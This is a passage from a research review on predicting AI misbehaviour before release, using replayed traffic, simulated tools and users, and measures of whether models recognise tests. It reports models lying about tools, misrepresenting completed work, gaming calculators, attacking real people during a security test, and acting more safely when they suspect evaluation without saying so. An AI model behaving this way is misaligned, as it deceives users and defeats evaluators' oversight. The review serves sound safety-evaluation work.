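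Three of the stress test's six misses on large changes were ties, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong predictions. The ties occurred because the test found no extremist content from any of the models. Excluding them narrows replay's lead on large changes to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. The ties still show a weakness in the stress test, since the real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

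### The registered tests

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and their method of scoring in advance. The main hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The second was that it would beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts. (They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear above a certain frequency, and their audit found none.)

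The score for each type is the average negative log-likelihood. If p is the forecast and r is the share of real responses with the misbehaviour, the score is

−[r · log p + (1 − r) · log(1 − p)],

and lower is better. To compare two methods, Williams and colleagues took the difference in score for each type and averaged the differences. They then reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination, which is about a million combinations for 20 types. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favours replay at least as strongly as the actual one does.

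The forecasts went through three versions. Williams and colleagues registered the first on 6 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated a day earlier, but the two weeks of traffic used to test the forecasts didn't begin until 12 March. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes.

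Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One was an error in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it made those estimates more accurate. The other was a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

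| Version | Types where replay beat "no change" | p | Types where replay beat Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The main hypothesis failed at every stage. In the corrected version, replay scored slightly worse on average than "no change". The second hypothesis has some support, but Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either rival.

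This result depends on the choice of score, which penalises an error of a given factor in proportion to how common the misbehaviour is. Three of the 20 types therefore largely determine the result. Replay did much worse than "no change" on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, its average would have been better than that of "no change". Extremist content, at 4.6 per 100,000, hardly affects the total, although a company might care about it more.

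According to Williams and colleagues, the failure occurred because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and the simulation had a fixed bias that mattered most where rates had changed little. Replay had a smaller error than the "no change" prediction on 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the other 9.

The 8 of 11 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing the types that changed most guarantees that a prediction of "no change" is wrong by at least 1.5-fold on each of them. Evaluators also can't make this selection before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change. They would have to treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate, knowing that some such predictions come from faults in the simulation.

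### Inputs or environment?

After the release, Williams and colleagues could measure how much of each error came from outdated openings. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removes the difference in inputs and leaves only the difference in environment, apart from chance. The total miss is then the product of two ratios:

r(X) / r(X → Y) = [r(X) / r(X → X)] · [r(X → X) / r(X → Y)].

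The first ratio on the right compares real use with a replay of the same model on the same kind of openings, so it measures the environment's effect. The second keeps the model and the simulated environment fixed and replaces old openings with new ones, so it measures the error caused by imperfect support in the inputs. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two errors partly cancel.

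Exchanging the openings never changed a rate by more than about 2.5-fold, so with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error for any of the 20 types would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment caused most of the largest errors.

Calculator hacking, the disguised use of the web browser for arithmetic, shows this most clearly. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If the change of openings accounts for a factor of at most 2.5, then GPT-5.4 produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000 in the simulation when it received openings from its own real conversations, compared with 35 in the product. The environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least 8.

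Chance can't explain this gap. The GPT-5.2 data contained about 200,000 conversations. If the replay used that many, the real rate would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to three or four. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model with different software, a problem they have since fixed. This is plausible because the misbehaviour is a tool call, which may depend on exactly how the model gets access to the tool. But they don't report repeating the GPT-5.4 forecast with the fixed software.

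Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one relatively common behaviour that they discovered in retrospect. A simulation can evidently reveal that a behaviour exists and still badly misestimate its frequency in a later model.

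The 2.5-fold limit comes from a test in which the inputs changed little. Both sets of openings came from the same product, and only about six weeks separated the end of the GPT-5.2 sample from the start of the GPT-5.4 one. This small shift in what users asked had a modest effect, but the test doesn't show what a larger shift would do. Williams and colleagues think even this error might shrink if evaluators used only the most recent conversations.

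Evaluators can't replay a new model on its own traffic before release, but they can replay the old model on its own traffic. If the old model's simulated rate differs from its real rate, the simulation caused the difference, and evaluators can try to correct for it. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. Multiplying this by 36.5/37.6 gives a corrected forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the uncorrected 36.5.

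For the nine types with published figures, this correction would have reduced the median error from about 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold, although it would have made some forecasts worse. It assumes that the simulation distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor. This assumption is least likely to hold when the new model uses its tools differently from the old one.

### Older, public conversations

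Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its traffic. To test how well they could predict a new model's behaviour without it, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Support is weaker here because the openings are two to three years older and come from different people.

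The average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI traffic to 2.44-fold with WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were right in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some forms of deception are hard to recognise without it. When the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for these forms of deception rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

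*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 types of misalignment. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also committed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one when given openings from WildChat conversations that took place long before the model existed. Old openings can evidently be enough to predict a behaviour's rate when ordinary questions trigger it.

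The predictions were much worse for six types of misalignment that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Errors for these types were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they report for all eight misalignment types, which include these six, so a few extreme cases may account for much of the difference. They suggest that the sample gave little support for predicting these behaviours, since about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and few resembled long tasks with tools.

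Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat openings with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and both methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This agreement doesn't establish that either ranking predicts behaviour in real use, because no production data from the other companies were available. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly reflect general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

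### Traffic outside the sample

The study includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business traffic, file attachments, conversations with the coding agent Codex, and "temporary" chats, which users can choose for privacy. People may well behave differently in a private chat or when they share a confidential file.

Williams and colleagues applied these exclusions to both the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing the two can't show how the model behaves in the excluded traffic. For that traffic, this is a structural violation of positivity. The comparison can also miss grader errors. If the graders overlook half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

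A new ability creates the same difficulty, so Williams and colleagues limit their claims to models without new abilities. A few users of the invented company's older chat product might have asked how to send money, and the new assistant might try to send it in a replay. But those requests would be a poor sample of what people ask once they know the assistant can send money.

### Forecasts in later system cards

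OpenAI has included replay forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, starting with a pilot for GPT-5.4. In that card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. It expected the real violation rates to be lower because the estimate didn't account for other safeguards around the model. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000, although changes in the method may make the two figures hard to compare.

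The card concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Calculator hacking and lying about tools both roughly tripled, so that conclusion was right only if tripling does not count as very significant.

OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations in the same way to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour before release. These forecasts did not provide a second test of the method because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates. The company says it will prioritise such checks in future cards.

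The GPT-5.6 card shows progress on the environment. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold, and most of the larger errors were for rare misbehaviours and could have been due to chance. The card also compares one simulation with another, rather than with real use, so that errors common to both simulations cancel. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer disallowed responses on mental health.

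OpenAI treated a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, without correcting for the number of types it tested. With ten types, that rule could produce about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies replay to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. A typical task of this kind can involve hundreds of tool calls, so OpenAI had another language model supply the tools' responses.

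## Can simulated tools and environments stand in for real ones?

A simulated tool is most trustworthy when the simulator can compute the true result of a call, for example by running the command on a copy of the code. When a language model must predict the result from old logs, its reply may look right but be wrong. This risk is greatest for actions that no earlier agent took.

### One new command

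Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing test in a billing program. The old agent read the test and the billing code, edited one line and ran the tests, which passed. The candidate starts the same way, but before editing anything it runs a script that resets the database. The old agent never ran this script, so the log contains no result for it.

If a language model simulates the tool and returns "Database reset", the candidate carries on, edits the same line and passes the tests. But the script might connect to a database that the whole company shares, which the command would have erased in real use. The evaluators would then record a success where the deployment would have had a serious failure. The log is also less useful after this point, even if the candidate returns to the old agent's commands, because running the tests after a reset may give a different result.

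In symbols, a run that starts with task x has probability

q(x) · q(a₁ | h₁) · P(e₁ | h₁, a₁) · q(a₂ | h₂) · P(e₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

where a is an action, e is its result and h is everything that happened before the action. The candidate supplies every q(a | h). The environment's rule P cancels when evaluators reweight old runs, but a simulator has to supply it for every situation that the candidate reaches, including those without data.

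As in the sepsis records, small departures accumulate. If the candidate has a 5% chance at each step of doing something that no log contains, the logs still cover 60% of its runs after 10 steps, 8% after 50, and about 4 in 100,000 after 200. These figures overstate the problem when a departure changes nothing. For example, reading two files in a different order doesn't change the code, so evaluators should judge support by the state of the environment rather than the exact sequence of commands.

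### OpenAI's simulated tools

Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the tools' replies with up to four aids. The last column shows each aid applied to the invented reset command.

| Aid | What it allows | Use for the reset command |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeating or adapting the results of similar calls | Little, because the old agent never ran it |
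| The code as it was at the time, in an isolated container | Actually running commands that need no network | Shows what the script contains, but not its effect on a shared database |
| A searchable collection of past calls and replies | Copying the usual form of a reply | Shows what a reply might look like |
| Read-only access to network services | Looking up what a request would return | Shows the data before the reset, but not after it |

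To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another GPT-5.4 model the shared opening of a task followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated. This model picked the simulated version as the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested seemed to help on its own.

The discriminator could evidently detect crude simulations, since it identified the unaided version 88% of the time. But the simulator and the discriminator were the same model and may have had the same blind spots. The real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the discriminator failed to detect a change of agent as well as a change of tools. Agents had alternately improved the simulator's and the discriminator's prompts over eight rounds, and the final figure may depend on when they stopped.

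An average near 50% can also hide failures in the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose the discriminator can only guess on 99% of tasks but detects every simulation on the remaining 1%, where the agent does something new and risky. The simulated version would still win 0.99 × 50% = 49.5% of the time.

Comparing misbehaviour rates gives more direct evidence. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks with simulated tools, the rates were similar to those in real use. This is the easiest case, because a model replayed on its own tasks tends to repeat its earlier steps. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run helps less when a new model takes a very different path. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these tasks, but no real rates to compare them with. They sampled only tasks for which they had the complete code.

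Simulators do much worse when they have to generate more of the session. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the first user message from 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model generate the later user messages and the tool outputs. To make the sessions more realistic, they tried running the tested model inside the real Claude Code software, and also rewriting each simulated step after another copy of the tested model criticized it. Even with the better of these techniques, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each judged the simulated session more realistic than the original less than 20% of the time. This test was harder than OpenAI's because the judge saw whole sessions instead of final turns that followed a real opening.

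### Right reply, wrong state

A simulated payment tool could reply "Payment sent" without reducing the account balance. The reply looks right, but an assistant that checks the balance will find the money still there and may pay again. Evaluators would then blame the assistant for an error that the simulator caused. A simulator can also hide an assistant's error, as in the database example, by leaving out the damage an action would have done.

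*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make such mistakes. In each of 400 cases from 167 small software environments, the researchers gave seven models the environment's complete state, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the code.

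The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy fell from between 36% and 72% for calls that made one change to at most 4% for calls that made five. GPT-5.4, which served as OpenAI's simulator, predicted the exact reply for 76% of the state-changing calls but the correct state for only 23%.

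These figures probably exaggerate the practical danger. A prediction counted as wrong if a single field differed, even one that nobody can predict without running the code, such as the time of the call. The models also answered without extended reasoning. OpenAI's simulator could avoid the problem for many commands by running them for real. Still, if a simulator gets only 1% of its state changes wrong, a run with 100 changes has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

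A simulator can reduce such errors by keeping a separate record of the current state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes a file and gets no output. Many steps later the agent tries to read the file and should get an error, but nothing in the earlier replies shows that the file is gone. The paper's simulator, Trace2Env, updates its record after each action and consults a library of rules and examples from old logs. It treats anything missing from the record as unknown rather than assuming it doesn't exist.

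Long and colleagues also used a good test of whether mistakes matter. They let an agent act in the simulation and then repeated its actions in the real environment. In two text-based games, the actions remained valid more often with Trace2Env than with ordinary prompting. *MCP-Persona* (2026) instead compares individual simulated replies with those from 50 real calls to the workplace app Lark. Its simulator starts each check from a reconstruction of the state before the real call, so a mismatch suggests an error in the simulated tool rather than a difference in starting data. But checking against logged calls doesn't test the simulator on calls that nobody has made.

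### A world model learned from logs

Evaluators can also train a small model on the logs to predict how the environment responds, which is called a world model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, built one called ADWM. The agent and the world model take turns, because the agent can't choose an action before it has seen the last result:

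1. ADWM takes a real starting observation from the logs and encodes it as 64 numbers.
2. An adapter converts the numbers into a form that the candidate's language model can read, and the candidate chooses an action.
3. Given the action and the history, ADWM starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, which produces the code for the next observation.
4. Other parts of the model predict the score and whether the task is over. If it isn't, the process returns to step 2.

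The estimate is the average score over 32 or 64 such runs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested this method on multi-step questions (HotpotQA), science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), all in text. They also weakened each candidate by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The table shows the two extremes.

| Test | Candidate, real score | Candidate, ADWM | Random actions, real score | Random actions, ADWM |
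|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| WebShop | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

The estimates for the unweakened candidates were three to seven times too high. In ALFWorld, an agent that acted at random never succeeded in 72 attempts, yet ADWM's estimates for it were 0.54 in one test and 0.78 in the other. One possible cause is that the researchers repeated successful runs, which were rare in the logs, five times in the training data.

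ADWM was better at ranking. Its rank correlation with the real scores (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation) averaged 0.82 over six tests, the five in the table and one that pooled two HotpotQA agents. The best of the five standard estimators, a form of reweighting, averaged 0.48, and plain reweighting averaged −0.61. But five of the six tests ranked only five versions of one agent, and the confidence intervals were very wide.

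The ranking task was also easy. Ranking the versions by how rarely they acted at random would have given an average correlation of about 0.95 across the five tests in the table, higher than ADWM's. Liu, Xiong and colleagues knew about this kind of shortcut, since they modified one rival estimator whose formula automatically gave lower scores to more random agents.

ADWM also keeps its simulations close to the logged data, which makes them more stable but less informative about new behaviour. It multiplies the probability of each logged run by the candidate's probabilities of taking the actions in that run. Reweighting also divides by the old agent's probabilities, but ADWM doesn't, because these are often unknown. Suppose the old agent read a file 90% of the time and reset the database 10% of the time, while the candidate does each half the time. Reweighting gives 50% for each. Without the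 division, the proportions stay at 90% and 10%, because both are multiplied by 0.5. The formula therefore doesn't generally recover the candidate's behaviour exactly, even under ideal conditions, although the paper states that it does. The candidate still chooses its own actions in the simulation, so the distortion affects only the results it receives, which lean towards situations where both agents would probably do the same thing.

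An action that nobody logged is a harder problem. ADWM takes its list of at most 256 possible actions from the logs, so a model trained on the old assistant's records would have no entry for making a payment. Liu, Xiong and colleagues did not test agents that behave entirely outside the logged range or agents from a different model family.

### Good rankings and wrong rates

Other simulators have also ranked agents well. *C-World* (2026), which creates simulated tool environments, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 with real execution. This supports using the simulator to choose between agents, but it doesn't show that the simulated failure rates are accurate, because a simulator that missed half of every agent's failures would still rank the agents perfectly.

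*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar pattern in robotics. A simulator based on Google's video generator Veo predicted how a robot's performance would vary across unfamiliar conditions, with a correlation of 0.86, but underestimated how often the robot succeeded. A method called SureSim corrects this kind of error by running a few trials both in simulation and in reality, then using the paired results to adjust many simulated runs. In one setting where simulated and real outcomes were only weakly correlated, adding the simulated runs gave no more precision than using the real trials alone.

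The same reasoning applies to an AI judge corrected with a few expert grades. By the formula for that case, if 10% of the simulated runs have a real counterpart, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results makes the estimate about 3.7 times as precise, while a correlation of 0.3 improves precision by less than 10%. If an agent could do damage, evaluators can do the real runs on an isolated copy of the system.

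### People react too

A chat replay is usually missing the user's part of the environment. If a new assistant is slightly more flattering in every reply, its effect on the user may build up over ten turns, but a replay of the tenth turn contains nine replies from the old assistant. Simulating several turns could capture this effect, though Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from doing so. Later turns may matter little for the misbehaviour they measured, or the simulated turns may not have been realistic enough to show a difference.

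*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and were seldom unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people tended to object. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

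Unrealistic simulated conversations sometimes still gave a fair estimate of the agent's success rate. Within groups of similarly difficult tasks, success rates with GPT-4o as the user differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the 8-point difference between groups of people. With another simulator, the gap was 22 points. These figures cover task completion, which is what τ-bench measures. A simulated customer who never gets angry is still a poor test of how an agent treats angry customers.

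*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Compared with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix both errors. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

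Even the human participants in the τ-bench study couldn't show how people's requests change as they get used to a system, because the researchers assigned their tasks.

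## What do test results show when the model can tell a test from real use?

Suppose the evaluators give the assistant a simulated payment tool, and it completes 1,000 transfers without a mistake. But every simulated account number begins with 000, and no real one does. If the assistant behaves differently when it sees such a number, the 1,000 transfers are weak evidence of what it would do with real money.

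Let f(s, t) be the failure rate in situation s, where t is 1 if the account number begins with 000 and 0 otherwise. The test measures f(s, 1), but failures in deployment depend on f(s, 0). Test and deployment have no overlap on t, which is a structural violation of positivity. The results carry over only if f(s, 1) = f(s, 0), that is, if the cue makes no difference to behaviour. We cannot confirm this from the test data, because they contain no case with t = 0.

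Even imperfect recognition can distort the results. Suppose the assistant recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. It fails 2% of the time when it takes a request to be real, and never otherwise. Its failure rate is then 0.05 × 2% = 0.1% in the test and 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% in the deployment, 19 times higher. Evaluators could correct the estimate by giving a weight of 19 to each test the assistant took for real, but they usually don't know which tests those were.

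### Detecting, saying and acting

A model may be able to detect a test without mentioning it, and may mention it without behaving differently. Researchers measure the ability to detect tests by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. They measure stated awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks such as "This appears to be a test." To find out whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, they have to change whether the model recognises it and keep everything else the same.

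Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier work in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed.

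In one serious case, a model's behaviour did not match what it said it believed. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the attack rate.

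These experiments were simulations, so the model may have disbelieved the warnings, though its answers suggest that it believed them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the scenario as a simulation. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can harm people.

### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

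Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's test awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals it should. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will check or grade the work.

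| Source of transcripts | Flagged as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
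| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector flagged nearly every traditional test, whether or not the test concerned safety. The model's written reasoning varied far more across tests. In the reward-hacking tests, which offer ways to get credit without doing the work, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in three-quarters of cases but wrote that it was in an alignment test in only about 1%. The zeros for the last four tests are expected because those tests measure ability and the monitor counted only statements about alignment tests.

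The detection figures measure whether GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked, which doesn't establish that it noticed the test while doing the task. If it did notice, and behaved differently as a result, very little of the test data would be informative about real use, because the detector mistook only about ten of some 16,000 test transcripts for real conversations. Only one of those came from the roughly 10,000 scheming tests.

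It matters less when the detector mistakes real conversations for tests. Williams and colleagues report that in most of these conversations, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. These mistakes show that deployment contains some situations that look like tests, but positivity only requires that the tests contain situations that look like deployment.

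### What equal flag rates can prove

Replayed conversations had almost the same flag rate as real ones. This is good evidence that replay avoids the obvious signs of a test, but it doesn't prove that the two sets of conversations are alike. Each flag is only a yes or no, so very different sets can have the same flag rate. For example, the detector might flag 5% of real conversations because they contain homework and 5% of replays because the web search returned an odd error. A model could then recognise those replays by the error.

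A large gap between a detector's two flag rates is much more informative than a small one. Like a classifier's error rate, the gap sets an upper limit on overlap, equal to 1 minus the gap. For traditional tests the limit is about 0.07. For replay the gap is only 0.26 percentage points, so the limit is 0.997. Overlap could still be much lower, because a better detector might find a much larger gap.

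The other two measures suggest that some difference between real use and replay remains. Stated awareness was about 2.6 times as common in real use as in replay (roughly 54 cases against 21, in samples of about 300,000 each), a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Reasoning about oversight was about 1.6 times as common in real use. Both are very rare in either setting, so the difference may have little effect on ordinary failure rates.

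A simulation can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to awareness. Replay underestimated GPT-5.4's calculator hacking by a factor of 21, probably because of the software that ran the model. Replay forecast the rate of stated awareness well, predicting 2.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 2.2. The real rate for GPT-5.2, by the same grader's count, was 10.3.

### Suspicious tasks and suspicious environments

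A model may suspect a test because the tools and users seem fake, or because the task itself is unusual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. It tests whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would sabotage safety research if a company used them as research assistants. The tests extend Petri, in which another model plays the users and tools, with a copy of Claude Code's tools and instructions.

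For comparison, the researchers used their own institute's logs of staff working with Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers reran those tasks in the simulation. If a model can tell the reruns from the real sessions, the simulated environment is making the test recognisable. If it can't, but still recognises the sabotage tests, the task must be the cause.

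Most of the models picked out the simulation less than half the time when shown a real session and a simulated one with ordinary tasks. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right in 62% of pairs. Differences between models may explain part of its success, because the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. In the sabotage tests, the models distinguished simulated from real sessions with high accuracy, and their reasoning often cited the high stakes.

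Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may do little to make a test less predictive. If a real deployment contains the same tasks, the model should be just as suspicious there and behave the same way. In the payment example, this would mean that real account numbers also began with 000. The argument is sound if the mix of tasks is the same in the test and in deployment. But the real sessions contained ordinary work, and the institute believes that models are probably not yet deployed in many of the high-stakes situations it tests. If so, there is no real behaviour in those situations to compare with the test.

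The models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they concede they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

A model can mention that it might be in a test without believing that it is. In the case study, models often mentioned the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. But if a model mentioned it in nearly every case, evaluators would have few cases without it for comparison.

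High rates of stated test awareness have already limited what outside testers could conclude. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes early tests by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but it saw so much stated awareness that it thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment.

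### Rewriting tests to look real

Evaluators can try to remove wording that reveals a prompt is a test. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, did this with 371 role-playing prompts that tempt a model to deceive someone. They scored each prompt with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of a model, here Llama 3.3 70B. A higher score meant the prompt looked more like real use.

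Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote seven versions of each prompt in a shorter, more conversational style. The researchers kept the version with the highest score, or the original if none scored higher. Six models answered both sets of prompts, and other AI models classified each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

| Answers from all six models | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
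| Deceptive | 79% | 54% |
| Honest | 9% | 21% |
| Refusal | 12% | 25% |

The models behaved better when the prompts looked more realistic, whereas evaluators usually fear that they will behave worse. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 205 deceptive answers to the original prompts and 97 to the more realistic rewrites. The smallest model, GPT-OSS 20B, hardly changed.

However, the rewriting changed the task as well as the style. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. Claude stayed in character and made an excuse about technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude advised honesty. Even a model that can't tell it is being tested could well lie when playing a character but not advise a real person to lie.

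Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand to confirm that they kept the original intent, but the printed examples show this change of role. They also found that deception fell more often where the probe score had risen more. This is consistent with an effect of awareness, but prompts that changed more in style may also have changed more in substance. To separate the effects of style and substance, evaluators could write four versions of each prompt, in which the model either plays the role or gives advice, in either an exam-like or a conversational style.

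The rewriting also only partly succeeded by its own measure. The share of prompts that the probe classed as real use rose from 15% to 26%, leaving about three-quarters classed as tests. Even if the probe had classed every prompt as real use, that would show only that the cues this probe can detect were gone.

Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company still thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

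### When a model says nothing

Models can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often, so a model's silence doesn't show that a test is realistic. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

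A model can also recognize a test and act on that without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without saying that they were being tested.

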